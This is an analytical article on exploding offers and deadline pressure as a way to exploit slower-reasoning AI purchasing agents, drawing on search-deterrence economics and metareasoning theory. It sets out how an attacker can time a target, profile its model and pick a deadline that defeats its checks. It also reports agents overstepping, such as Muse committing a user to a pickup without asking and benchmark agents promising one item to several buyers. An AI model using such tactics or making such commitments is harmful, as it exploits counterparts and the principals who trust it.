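# Deadline pressure and exploding offers as attacks on slower-reasoning AI agents

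## What the attack is and whom it threatens

In a deadline attack, one party tries to profit by making an answer due before another party can work out whether to accept an offer. Sellers have long tried this on people, and it can also be used against AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal for someone by reading messages, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and acting without approval of each step. The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. The agent that sets or exploits the time limit is the attacker, and the agent that faces it is the target.

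Most agents of this kind run on a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing the answer that the counterpart sees, many models reason in writing, comparing options, doing sums and checking their conclusions. This reasoning often improves the answer, but each token takes time to produce. A model that generates 100 tokens a second needs 5 seconds for 500 reasoning tokens and 30 seconds for 3,000. Longer reasoning therefore delays the reply if the model and machine stay the same. Hardware and slow web pages also affect response time, so a model that reasons at length on a fast machine may still answer before one that reasons briefly on a slow machine.

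Latency is the time between receiving a message and delivering a reply, including any reasoning, but experiments do not always count the reasoning. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) ran negotiations between pairs of language-model agents and simulated a delay of one minute for every 150 words of message, without counting reasoning tokens.

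### A quote that expires in twenty seconds

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent is buying 1,000 valves for a small manufacturer. A supplier's agent quotes $9.60 a valve and says the quote expires in 20 seconds. This is an exploding offer, which the buyer must accept within a short time and can't return to later.

If the purchasing agent lets the quote lapse, the firm can buy from its usual supplier at $9.10 a valve. Delivery would take a week longer, which would cost the firm about 20 cents a valve. That purchase is the agent's outside option, meaning what it gets if it makes no deal with this counterpart. The agent's reservation value, the worst terms it should accept, is therefore $9.30 a valve. The quote is a bad one because it is 30 cents a valve above that, or $300 on the order.

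But the agent does not know the $9.30 figure at the start. It has to ask the usual supplier for a current price and delivery date, and estimate what a week's delay costs. Suppose the enquiries take 15 seconds, the reasoning takes 3,000 tokens at 100 a second, and writing the reply takes 2 seconds, for a total of 47 seconds. Deliberation cost is the time, computation and money that an agent spends working out what an offer is worth, and here nearly all of it is time. At $10 per million tokens, the reasoning costs three cents, which any principal would pay to avoid losing $300. But the agent needs 27 seconds more than the offer allows, and it cannot buy that time.

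The agent could cut its work to fit the deadline. With 2 seconds set aside for the reply, it could spend the other 18 reasoning without contacting the usual supplier, or it could make its enquiries and have 3 seconds, about 300 tokens, to interpret the answers. If it cuts nothing, time runs out before it finishes reasoning, and the outcome depends on its default action, which is what it does in that situation. An agent that accepts by default costs its principal $300. One that refuses by default gives the supplier nothing, but it would also have refused a quote of $8.90 that would have saved its principal $400.

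### What each side controls

The attacker chooses when to send the offer and how long it stays open. It can time the target's earlier replies and then set a deadline slightly shorter than the target's response time. Because the attacker also writes the messages, it can make the offer take longer to evaluate. For example, a quote with three delivery schedules and a rebate that depends on next year's volume takes more reasoning than a single price. The attacker can also add urgency cues, which are words or a timer signaling that time or stock is running out, whether or not that is true.

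The attacker's speed also matters, and it depends only partly on having a better model or a faster machine. A supplier's agent has the supplier's cost data and can prepare a quote overnight, while the buyer's agent can't start evaluating the quote until it arrives. Two agents running the same model on the same hardware can therefore have very different amounts of work left at that point.

The target controls how many tokens it spends, which enquiries it makes first, what it prepares in advance and, if its designers planned for one, its default action. It can also ask for more time. Its principal sets the spending limit and decides whether a person must approve each deal. Requiring approval protects against some bad purchases but adds that person's response time to the latency. The target may also track time poorly, because a language model has no clock unless the surrounding software supplies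 one. Sehgal and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has a decent offer and 30 seconds left. If the model does not register how little time remains, it may hold out for slightly better terms and lose the deal.

In this threat model, the attacker uses only prices, messages and timing. An honest trader may make all the same moves, so the attack is hard to recognise from any single message. The threat model excludes breaking into the target's systems and prompt injection, which is the planting of hidden commands in text that an agent reads.

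The attacker's gain should be measured against the deal the two sides would have reached with enough time. A buyer's agent that had finished its work would have paid at most $9.30 a valve, so a supplier that sells at $9.60 gains at least 30 cents a valve from the deadline. Sometimes the gain is larger, because with more time the target would have bought elsewhere and the attacker would have sold nothing.

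Agents are most exposed when they have authority to commit money, deal in goods that are hard to value, and have alternatives that take time to check. An agent buying a standard part under a firm price ceiling has little to work out, so it loses little when a counterpart hurries it.

### Three routes to the gain

The attack can work by stopping the target from looking elsewhere. A buyer that must answer now cannot collect other quotes first, and if it lets the offer go, it cannot come back. Faster reasoning helps only a little, because other sellers and their websites take time to respond. In NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), Emily Pfeiffer, a retail analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that AI "gets you the best answer it can as quickly as possible", and the reporter cautions that the first price an agent shows may not be the best. A short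 deadline prevents the agent from checking that price against others.

A second way to attack is to stop the target from thinking through the offer it already has. This can cause harm even when there is no other seller, for instance if the target misses a penalty clause that it would have noticed on a full reading. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) uses the term "temporal exhaustion" for strict time limits or step budgets that leave an agent too little capacity to complete its required checks. The agent then has to choose between failing at its task and skipping the checks. The paper is about safety rules in general, but a purchasing agent with 20 seconds to read a contract faces the same choice. The value of the lost thinking varies, since a hasty judgment is sometimes the one the agent would have reached anyway.

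An attacker can get in first without setting a deadline. When there is a single item or a small stock at a low price, the faster agent takes it while the slower one is still working out whether it wants it. An agent can also get in first by reserving items. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes an experiment by the technology site The Verge with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, on the luxury resale site The RealReal, which lets a shopper reserve an item for 20 minutes. Muse renewed its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours without buying any, and during that time nobody else could buy them. This was a journalist's test, and it doesn't show that traders already do this for profit. It does show that when a program can renew a hold indefinitely, a rule that gives one shopper time to think can keep everyone else from buying the item.

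Different remedies work against different routes. Free recall, the ability to look elsewhere and then return to an earlier offer on the same terms, restores the buyer's chance to search and to think, but it doesn't help if a faster agent has already bought the item. A faster model helps in a race for the last item and in reading a long contract, but helps much less when other sellers cause the delay.

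### Real, chosen and false deadlines

Many time limits are not attacks. A fishmonger has to sell before the fish spoils, and a metal dealer who holds a price for an hour bears the loss if the market rises. These are real deadlines, because waiting can lose the counterpart money whatever the target does. With a chosen deadline, the counterpart could keep the offer open at little or no cost but withdraws it anyway. A false deadline is announced but not enforced. For example, a supplier says an offer expires in 20 seconds, but the same price is still available an hour later.

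According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers model time pressure as a function of the time available, T_a, and the time required, T_r. A time limit need not create pressure. If the purchasing agent needs 47 seconds, a ten-minute deadline changes nothing, but with a 20-second deadline T_a is smaller than T_r and it cannot finish in time. The paper also notes that familiar sales lines, such as "only one left" or a claim that another buyer is coming back this afternoon, may convey urgency that does not match the time actually available. A false deadline exploits this mismatch, because the true T_a may be longer than T_r but the target acts on the shorter time in the message.

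A target can expose a false deadline by letting it pass and asking again, but it risks losing a good offer if the offer does expire. This test cannot distinguish a chosen deadline from a real one, because the offer disappears in both cases. The difference is how much waiting would harm the counterpart, which the target usually cannot observe. Mixed cases are probably common. For example, changes in the price of brass might justify a ten-minute limit on the valve quote, but the supplier might cite them to justify allowing only 20 seconds.

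A time limit is an attack to the extent that the gain from it depends on the target's slowness. One way to test this is to imagine a target that could value and compare offers instantly. The fishmonger would still want to sell to that buyer before closing time, and the metal dealer would still want protection against a rising market. But a supplier with steady costs would gain nothing from its 20-second limit, because the buyer would see at once that $9.60 was too much. By the same test, a trader can attack with a real deadline. For example, a fishmonger's agent might have its offer ready at noon but hold it back until a minute before closing to leave the buyer no time to think.

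An agent's own instructions can also put it under pressure. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that trade in a simulated second-hand market, compared agents whose instructions contained deal targets and deadlines with agents whose instructions did not. The agents under pressure committed to 1,921 deals, against 1,457 for the others, and made more attempts to promise the same item to several buyers. The instructions introduced targets and deadlines together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A counterpart that learns of such a deadline can hold back its offer until the deadline is close.

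### How far agents already buy and negotiate

In late 2026 most consumers who shop with AI use it to choose goods and then pay for them themselves. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts the share of orders that agents placed that day at about one in 6,150. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites New York Times figures showing that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, about 2,000 times as much. Agent orders may grow quickly from this small base. Stripe's head of economic research called the technology three months old, and *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast by the chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song that agents' share of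 US holiday purchases, now below 1%, could reach 10% next year. Her firm advises companies on such projects, so she has a commercial interest in the forecast.

Company purchasing is closer to the valve example. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the purchasing start-up Lio, said on an investors' podcast in October 2026 that large firms have rarely haggled over purchases below $50,000 because they lack the staff, so even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk (summarised in Chinese in 鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*). That argument holds as long as the firm would otherwise have paid the full invoice, because a deadline then can't push the price above that amount. It weakens as the agent takes over purchases that people used to negotiate.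 Lio's customers begin by having a person approve every round and later let the agent negotiate alone, in some cases over hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Negotiation between two agents on behalf of ordinary consumers is rarer. *When Agents Meet* (2026), by Salesforce researchers Venkit, Wu and colleagues, still presents a car buyer's assistant talking to three dealers' sales agents as a near-future scenario. Muse can already negotiate for its users, though, and one incident shows how little a user may supervise it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a Toronto man selling a keyboard gave Muse standing permission to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard without asking him again, and the buyer waited outside his building for about 20 minutes while the seller was away.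 Nobody had set a deadline, but an agent that can make such commitments without a further check can also make them in a hurry.

Retailers disagree about whether to admit these agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), while the e-commerce platform Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In August, it had asked a federal appeals court to reconsider a ruling that let the AI company Perplexity's assistant, Comet, keep shopping on Amazon's site (MediaPost, 2026, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*). Amazon runs its own agent, which The Information describes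 as completing purchases on other shops' sites for Amazon customers. Blocks like Amazon's narrow an agent's search before any counterpart sets a deadline. An agent that cannot open Amazon's pages cannot use Amazon's price as its outside option, however long another seller keeps an offer open.

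## How an exploding offer stops a buyer from looking elsewhere

With 20 seconds to answer the valve quote, the purchasing agent had too little time to think or to look for other offers. Economists have mostly studied the second problem. They isolate it by assuming a buyer that reasons instantly and never makes a mistake, and they find that an exploding offer harms even this buyer. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) presents the model that several later experiments adapt. Armstrong and Zhou use the term "search deterrence" for sales tactics that make it harder to come back and buy later, so that fewer customers leave to look at rival offers.

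A time limit can last for days and still be too short for the buyer to look elsewhere. *Exploding offers and buy-now discounts* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a life insurer whose quote is valid for ten days. The customer needs more than ten days to get a quote from anyone else because of the medical tests involved, and so has to decide without one.

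### What a rational buyer does

A buyer meets a seller who asks a price P. The buyer can tell at once what the item is worth to it, u, but the seller can't. Buying now gives the buyer a surplus of x = u − P. The buyer also has an outside option that would give it a gain of v. It knows how likely each value of v is, but it must leave the seller and pay a search cost, s, to learn the actual value.

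Under free recall, a buyer that looks elsewhere ends up with the better of v and x. The benefit of looking is therefore

S(x) = E[max(v, x)] − x,

where E is the average over all the values v might take. This benefit shrinks as x grows, because a buyer with a good offer in hand has less to gain elsewhere. The buyer looks if S(x) is greater than s, and otherwise buys on the spot.

Under an exploding offer, a buyer that leaves can expect only the average of v minus s, so it should accept any surplus above that.

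Suppose v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and s is 0.02. In the valve example, these could be dollars per valve. Another supplier's offer would then be worth up to $1 a valve to the firm, and finding out would cost 2 cents a valve, or $20 on the order. The outside option beats x with probability 1 − x, and by an average of (1 − x)/2 when it does, so S(x) = (1 − x)²/2. This equals 0.02 when x is 0.8. With free recall, the buyer therefore stops searching only if the first offer gives it a surplus of at least 0.8. Under an exploding offer, it accepts any surplus of at least 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48.

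Suppose an offer has a surplus of 0.5. With free recall, the buyer looks elsewhere. Half the time it finds something worse and comes back for the 0.5, and half the time it finds something better, worth 0.75 on average. Its average surplus is 0.625, or 0.605 after the search cost. If the offer explodes, the buyer can take 0.5 or leave for an average of 0.48 after the search cost. It correctly takes the 0.5, but is still 0.105 worse off than with free recall, or $105 on 1,000 valves.

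Refusing does not escape the harm either. With a surplus of 0.4 the buyer should walk away from an exploding offer, and it then gets 0.48 on average. With free recall it would have averaged 0.56, because it could have come back after a disappointing search. The same formulas give the losses at other values:

| Surplus from the offer | Average result with free recall | Best reply if the offer explodes | Average result if it explodes | Loss |
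|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.525 | Leave | 0.48 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | Leave | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | Accept | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | Accept | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.725 | Accept | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Accept | 0.8 | 0 |

The buyer loses most from a deadline on a middling offer, one it is unsure whether to accept. A deadline on an excellent offer does no harm, because the buyer would have accepted it anyway.

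### When the tactic pays the seller

An exploding offer gains the seller some sales and loses others. Under free recall, a buyer with a surplus of 0.5 would come back half the time, and a buyer with a surplus of 0.4 would come back 40% of the time. Under an exploding offer, the first always buys and the second never does. If surpluses are spread evenly among buyers, the sales gained from buyers with surpluses between 0.48 and 0.8 equal the sales lost from buyers below 0.48.

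If high-value buyers are more common than low-value ones, the demand curve is concave, so each further rise in price drives away more customers than the one before. Armstrong and Zhou prove that an exploding offer is then at least as profitable as free recall, provided some buyers would have bought on the spot anyway. If the demand curve is convex, each further rise drives away fewer customers, and free recall is at least as profitable. *Exploding Offers* reverses the roles, with a buyer pressing a seller who has a limited time to sell an asset. There too, the best choice depends on what other offers are likely to turn up, and the paper's conclusion is that "almost anything can occur".

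Tactics milder than exploding offers raise a seller's profit more reliably. One is the buy-now discount, a lower price for customers who buy on their first visit. For example, a landlord asking $900 a month might accept $850 from a tenant who agrees immediately. The discount earns the seller more than free recall, which lets customers return later and pay the same price, whenever demand is log-concave. Demand is log-concave when each equal rise in price drives away a larger percentage of the remaining customers than the last. Every concave demand curve meets this condition, as do many others. A seller can also charge a non-refundable deposit to hold the price, as one kitchen company did for £50.

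Armstrong and Zhou compare these tactics in an example where u and v both range evenly from 0 to 1 and search costs 1/18, or about 0.056. Under free recall, the best price is 0.278, and only a fifth of the seller's customers buy without looking elsewhere. The best buy-now scheme keeps that price for immediate purchase and adds 0.121, or 43%, for anyone who comes back, so the "discount" is a surcharge on looking around. Under this scheme, about 70% of customers buy at once, the seller's profit rises by 13%, and buyers lose 2% of their total gain. A deposit of 0.083 raises profit by the same amount, but buyers lose about twice as much. Because demand is a straight line in this example, an exploding offer earns no more than free recall, yet it leaves buyers 6% worse off.

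A seller that can commit to its terms has little reason to make an exploding offer, because a well-chosen buy-now discount always does better. But an exploding offer is simpler to announce, and a seller that can't commit may end up with the same result as an exploding offer even if it doesn't want to.

### When every seller does it

The outside option is usually another seller, who can use the same tactics. Armstrong and Zhou model a market with two sellers and linear demand. When both sellers make exploding offers, prices rise because buyers compare less, and buyers end up with products that suit them less well. Some respond by buying nothing. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, because each has an incentive to deter search whatever its rival does, but when both do so, their total profit is lower than if buyers could freely return to earlier offers. Buy-now discounts raise the sellers'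 joint profit only when searching takes buyers little effort.

Exploding offers also do the most damage to the market as a whole when searching is easy. When checking the other seller takes almost no effort, about 40% of buyers buy from the first seller without doing so if offers explode, compared with hardly any if offers stay open.

Akin and Platt, in *Exploding versus Recallable Offers*, find that buyers sometimes gain from exploding offers. In their model, all sellers supply the same product, quotes reach each buyer at random intervals, and a buyer pays a penalty for each day it goes past its deadline without buying. A seller whose quote expires at once must price it low enough to attract buyers who have just started looking, while a seller whose quote stays open can charge more and wait for buyers to run out of time. If quotes arrive fairly often, both kinds of seller survive, and buyers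 would be better off without the open quotes. Buyers and sellers combined, however, would be better off if all quotes stayed open, because a buyer that holds an open quote always buys by its deadline.

The two models give different results largely because they describe different kinds of purchase. In Armstrong and Zhou's model, products differ, and a buyer that stops early may miss the one that suits it. In Akin and Platt's model, only the price differs, so a low enough price makes up for stopping early. Akin and Platt's model fits better when an agent is buying standard parts from many suppliers, and Armstrong and Zhou's fits better when it is choosing a contractor or a flat.

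### Should a buyer believe the deadline?

Pan and Zhao (2019) show in *Commitment and Cheap Talk in Search Deterrence* that a deadline's credibility depends on whether the seller can change its price. If the price is fixed and the seller still has stock, it earns the price by serving a returning buyer and nothing by turning the buyer away. A rational buyer should therefore ignore the deadline and treat the offer as open.

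A buyer that returns to a seller reveals that its search went badly, and a seller that can set a new price can take advantage of this. Suppose returning costs the buyer a small amount, r. Once the buyer has returned, the seller can raise the price above what the buyer expected by any amount less than r and still make the sale. A buyer that foresees this will expect the higher price, but then the seller can raise it further. Armstrong and Zhou show that in the only stable outcome, nobody returns. The market then works as if every offer exploded, even if no seller mentions a deadline.

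In theory, this holds for any positive r, however small. It seems unlikely that a fraction of a cent would stop all customers from returning in a real market, since the argument depends on buyers foreseeing every step of the escalation. When returning is free, the price in Armstrong and Zhou's example rises only modestly, from 0.251 on the first visit to 0.286 on the next. A binding maximum price, such as a label that the sales assistant has no authority to exceed, also stops the escalation.

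Pan and Zhao tested these predictions at the University of Melbourne in 2018, with 314 people who played 22 rounds as buyers or sellers. Sellers chose a price of 10, 20 or 30. The item was worth 40 to three-quarters of buyers and 20 to the rest, and a buyer who looked elsewhere was equally likely to find an alternative worth 9 or 29. A high-value buyer should accept a binding exploding offer at 20, because the surplus of 20 is slightly more than the average alternative of 19. The seller then earns 15 on average, compared with 11.25 from the best open offer.

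When sellers could make binding commitments, 62% of their offers were exploding. When they could not announce what they would do later, they turned returning buyers away only 4% of the time, much as the theory predicts. In another version, sellers could announce a deadline and then ignore it. They announced an exploding offer but kept it open in 54% of cases, so about six in seven of their announced deadlines were false.

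The false deadlines worked anyway. High-value buyers were about 52 percentage points less likely to look elsewhere when the seller claimed the offer would expire than when it said the offer would stay open. A binding deadline lowered that likelihood by only about 10 points more. Buyers grew more sceptical over the rounds, but the experiment matched people at random each round, so no seller could gain or lose a reputation for keeping its word. A selling agent that deals with the same firms every week might find it worthwhile to enforce a few deadlines so that buyers believe the rest.

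In the published version of the study, sellers who could change their prices lied in the opposite direction. They promised low future prices to lure buyers back after a search, then raised them (Pan and Zhao, 2023). A promise to hold a price therefore deserves as much suspicion as a deadline, unless it binds the seller.

A buyer can also learn something from a deadline. Armstrong and Zhou point out that a seller has a particular reason to stop the buyer from looking elsewhere when it knows that rivals have attractive offers. If sellers set deadlines mainly in that situation, a buyer that receives one should raise its estimate of the offers elsewhere.

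### How people respond

In laboratory experiments, people often reject exploding offers they should accept. In *Search deterrence in experimental consumer goods markets*, Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang (2018) set up a market in which exploding offers were the most profitable choice for sellers. Human buyers were three times as likely to wrongly reject such an offer as to wrongly accept one. Buyers who scored badly on a test of careful reasoning wrongly rejected more offers. In exit surveys, buyers did not complain of unfairness. Brown and colleagues suspect that a hurried person's first instinct is to reject an offer with a deadline.

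The sellers also made fewer exploding offers than would have been profitable, even allowing for the buyers' excessive refusals, according to the working paper *Exploding Offers with Experimental Consumer Goods* (Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang, 2014). They held back less when the buyers were computerised, which suggests that they had been sparing people's feelings. Of all the laboratory results, this one bears most directly on AI agents, because human customers are partly protected from exploding offers by a reluctance that sellers may not feel towards a program.

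In *Take it or leave it*, Sugden, Wang and Zizzo (2019) varied the time limit. Each of their 209 participants did 30 shopping tasks, in which six price cards turned over one by one, either every 4 seconds or every 12. Five of the offers had prices between 0 and 10 and stayed available. The other offer, always among the first three, had a price between 0 and 4, and in half of the tasks it vanished when the next card turned over. Participants had 10 points to spend and kept what was left.

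The tighter time limit made people less likely to accept the vanishing offer, contrary to what Sugden and colleagues expected. When the expected gain from waiting equalled the gain from accepting, people accepted 55% of the time with 4 seconds to decide and 69% with 12. They leaned towards the sure gain at both speeds, but less so when rushed. Fear of regret made no detectable difference. The stakes were small, with average earnings of about £10, and the choice was simple enough that people picked a plainly worse offer in under 2% of tasks at either speed. A contract with several clauses might give a different result.

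Other experiments suggest the opposite. Sugden and colleagues describe one by Huck and Wallace in which people searched too much when offers stayed open and too little when the first shop's offer was time-limited. Many participants seem not to have realised that the first shop might charge less if they came back, so its first offer would have looked better to them than it was.

An exploding offer can leave the proposer worse off even when it is accepted. In *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way*, Lau, Bart and colleagues (2014) ran hiring experiments in which the recipient of an offer could accept it and then raise or lower the proposer's payoff. Many proposers chose exploding offers and earned substantially less as a result, mainly because recipients accepted and then retaliated. A customer who pays once and leaves has fewer ways to retaliate than a new employee does.

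Online shoppers also resist time limits. In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023), Jillian Hmurovic, Cait Lamberton and Kelly Goldsmith pooled earlier results with new experiments and found that the gains retailers get from limited-time offers in shops may not appear online. Lamberton told Knowledge at Wharton that the team varied the product and the size of the discount, but a countdown clock still did not increase purchases. In one experiment with a 30% discount on pizza, some people who saw an unexplained time limit wondered whether the ingredients were about to go off. Limits with an outside reason, such as a birthday or Christmas, did somewhat better. In *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness*, Ubal and Canayaz (2023) interviewed the three researchers, who said that the positive effects they found were mostly in steps that required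 almost nothing of the shopper, such as opening an email.

The researchers attribute this resistance to how easy it is to search and to shoppers' awareness that someone is trying to persuade them. But a day-long sale leaves plenty of time to check other websites, so it deters search far less than an offer that gives one customer a few seconds to decide. These findings are therefore weak evidence about exploding offers in the strict sense.

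### What carries over to software

The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.48 do not depend on human psychology, so they also apply to a program. Lowering the search cost does not by itself help the agent. If the search cost in the example falls from 0.02 to zero, the threshold under an exploding offer rises only from 0.48 to 0.5, and the loss at a surplus of 0.5 grows from 0.105 to 0.125. The loss grows because the agent has more to gain from searching, but the deadline still prevents it from searching and then returning to the offer.

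Having many other sellers helps much more. Suppose the agent can refuse the exploding offer and then enquire for free with ten other sellers, whose offers stay open and are each worth anything from 0 to 1. The best of ten such offers averages 0.91, so the agent should refuse any exploding offer worth less than that. Being unable to return to the exploding offer then loses the agent at most about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.125 when there is only one alternative. If the ten sellers also make exploding offers and the agent has to consider them one at a time, it can still expect about 0.86. Armstrong and Zhou note in their 2011 paper that a ban on returning has no effect when the number of sellers is unlimited, because a buyer who can always find another seller never wants to go back.

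This protection depends on the alternatives being independent. Ten websites that resell one supplier's valves amount to one alternative. Specialised goods may have only two or three sellers, and in those cases Armstrong and Zhou's results for two sellers are the better guide.

A software agent can also search before an offer expires. A person at a car dealership can't visit another dealer before answering, but an agent can send ten enquiries as soon as the offer arrives. If the replies come back in time, the offer no longer deters search. In the valve example, the agent would have had time for the enquiries but not for the reasoning.

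Search deterrence also requires the seller to recognise a returning customer. An agent can test whether a one-time offer was really made only once by asking again from a new session. This works for anonymous purchases of standard goods, but it works badly for an order of 1,000 valves to an unusual specification, because the order identifies the buyer even under another name. It fails wherever sellers require agents to identify themselves.

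The human reactions are the results least likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent that maximises its principal's gain doesn't instinctively avoid deadlines or retaliate after accepting an offer. It is suspicious of sales tactics only if its designers or training made it so. Language models may have picked up such habits from human writing, but finding out would require testing the models themselves. A seller facing an agent without these reactions has less reason to fear an irritated refusal, and so more reason to set a deadline.

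## How a short deadline stops an agent from thinking

The buyers in Armstrong and Zhou's model can tell at once what an offer is worth to them. An AI agent usually has to work that out from a price list, a contract or delivery terms. A short deadline can stop the agent before it works out anything useful, whether or not there are other sellers to consult.

Economists use the term bounded rationality for choices that people or machines make without the time, information or mental capacity to find the best one. Larson and Sandholm (2000), in *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who recognised in 1955 that cognitive limits keep people from acting as economic theory predicts. One way to model such limits is to write down a reasoning procedure and study its consequences, as Rubinstein (2021) does with four models in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*.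 The theory of deadlines mostly treats thinking as an action instead. Like sending an enquiry, thinking uses resources and has a value, and the question is how much of it a sensible agent with a slow machine would do.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a purchasing agent receives an offer that has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. A good offer is worth 10 units of money to the principal, a bad one costs 20, and refusing is worth 0. An agent that accepts without checking the offer gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit on average.

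Now let the agent check the offer and accept only if it passes. If the check is right with probability q, whether the offer is good or bad, the average gain is

7q − 6(1 − q) = 13q − 6.

A check that is right 60% of the time raises the average from 1 to 1.8. The average rises to 4.4 if the check is right 80% of the time, 5.7 at 90%, and 7 if the check is always right.

A weak check adds so little because it also rejects good offers. At 60% accuracy, the agent avoids an average loss of 3.6 from bad offers but gives up an average gain of 2.8 from good ones. Below 7/13, or about 54%, it gives up more than it avoids losing, so it does better to ignore the check and accept. The first few seconds of thinking may therefore be worth nothing, because they cannot yet change what the agent should do.

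### When to stop thinking

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) summarises Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 rule that an agent should keep thinking while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from the delay. The value of a computation is that improvement minus that loss.

Suppose the agent's check is right 53% of the time after 5 seconds, 60% after 10, 80% after 20, 90% after 40 and always after 90, and each second of waiting reduces its gain by 0.03. Going from 20 seconds to 40 adds 1.3 to the average gain and loses 0.6 to waiting, so the extra time is worthwhile. Going from 40 to 90 adds another 1.3 but loses 1.5. With no deadline, the agent should stop at 40 seconds, with an average gain of 4.5 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

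An agent that looks only one 5-second step ahead would never start thinking, which can be a serious mistake here. It would lose 0.15 in the first step and gain nothing, because 53% is below the useful level. Larson and Sandholm name Russell and Wefald's method among those that rely on this kind of short-sighted control.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes the same balance for a computer deciding whether to give a patient in intensive care a costly treatment. The longer the computer works, the more precise and useful its estimate of the chance that the patient has the condition. Horvitz multiplies this usefulness by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the patient waits. The product rises to a peak and then declines, and the computer should act at the peak.

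Horvitz then compares a slow method that ends up precise with a quick one that is rough but improves sooner. The slow method is more useful when the patient has time, but the quick one is more useful if the patient's breathing suddenly worsens. In an emergency, the best choice is a rule that an expert stored beforehand, which gives a mediocre answer at once and never improves. In a negotiation, the counterpart can cause this shift by shortening the deadline, which can push the target from careful reading to a quick scan and then to the default action.

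Programs that offer this trade-off between time and quality are called anytime algorithms, and *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys how to control them. Their performance profile records how good the answer tends to be after each amount of time, like the accuracy figures above. Some keep a usable answer ready throughout and can stop at any moment, while others must be given the stopping time in advance because they arrange their work to finish then. A language model that reasons at length before writing its answer is closer to the second kind, because it may have no answer to send if the offer lapses while it is still reasoning.

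### How an attacker picks the deadline

An attacker that knows the target's performance profile can use it to choose the best deadline. The attacker may not need inside knowledge to learn that profile. If the target runs on a public model, the attacker can rent the same model, give it offers similar to those it plans to make, and measure how often the model judges them correctly in a given time.

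| Deadline | Accuracy of the check | Average gain | Gain after waiting costs | Bad offers that the target accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s or more | 90% | 5.7 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 20 s | 80% | 4.4 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 10 s | 60% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 5 s | 53% (not worth using) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A deadline of more than 40 seconds has no effect, because the target would have stopped thinking by then. The target loses only 0.7 when the deadline is cut to 20 seconds, but another 2.3 when it is cut to 10. An attacker selling a bad offer gains most from the cut that pushes the target's accuracy just below 54%. As accuracy falls towards that level, the chance of a sale rises gradually to 46%, but just below it the target stops using its check and accepts every offer. The attacker therefore doesn't need to demand an instant reply, only one that comes before the check is accurate enough to trust.

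All this assumes that the target accepts when it has no time to think. With these payoffs, accepting is the better default only if more than two-thirds of offers are good, since at two-thirds the expected gain (10 × 2/3) equals the expected loss (20 × 1/3). The example's 70% is just above that threshold. At 65%, accepting unexamined offers loses 0.5 on average, so the target should refuse by default. It should also refuse at 70% if a bad offer loses it more than about 23. A target that treats a short deadline as a sign of a bad offer may already put the chance of a good one below two-thirds.

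When the target refuses by default, an attacker with a bad offer does best with a deadline just long enough for the target to trust its check. A 5-second deadline earns the attacker nothing, while a very long one makes the check more likely to catch the bad offer. Suppose 60% of offers are good and the check is right with probability q. Following the check then yields 14q − 8, so the target will trust it if it is right more than 57% of the time. On the profile above, the check reaches that level at slightly under 10 seconds, when it still approves a bad offer about 43% of the time. Refusing by default therefore more than halves the attacker's chance of a sale, but deadline pressure can still work.

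Time pressure can be measured as the share of the required time that is missing, (T_r − T_a)/T_r, where T_r is the time required and T_a is the time available. A paper by Peta Masters and co-workers in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) takes this formula from an earlier study with 197 participants, where it matched the pressure people reported better than two other measures did. The purchasing agent that needed 47 seconds for the valve quote and had 20 was missing 57% of the time it needed. An agent that needed 470 seconds and had 443 would also be 27 seconds short, but it would be missing only 6%.

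That share describes how hurried a person feels, but it poorly predicts how much a program loses. In the table, the target keeps a third of its net gain with 10 seconds, a quarter of the time it would choose to take. With 20 seconds, half the time it would choose, it keeps more than four-fifths. The loss depends on the shape of the profile, which can differ between two agents with the same T_r.

### A test with language models

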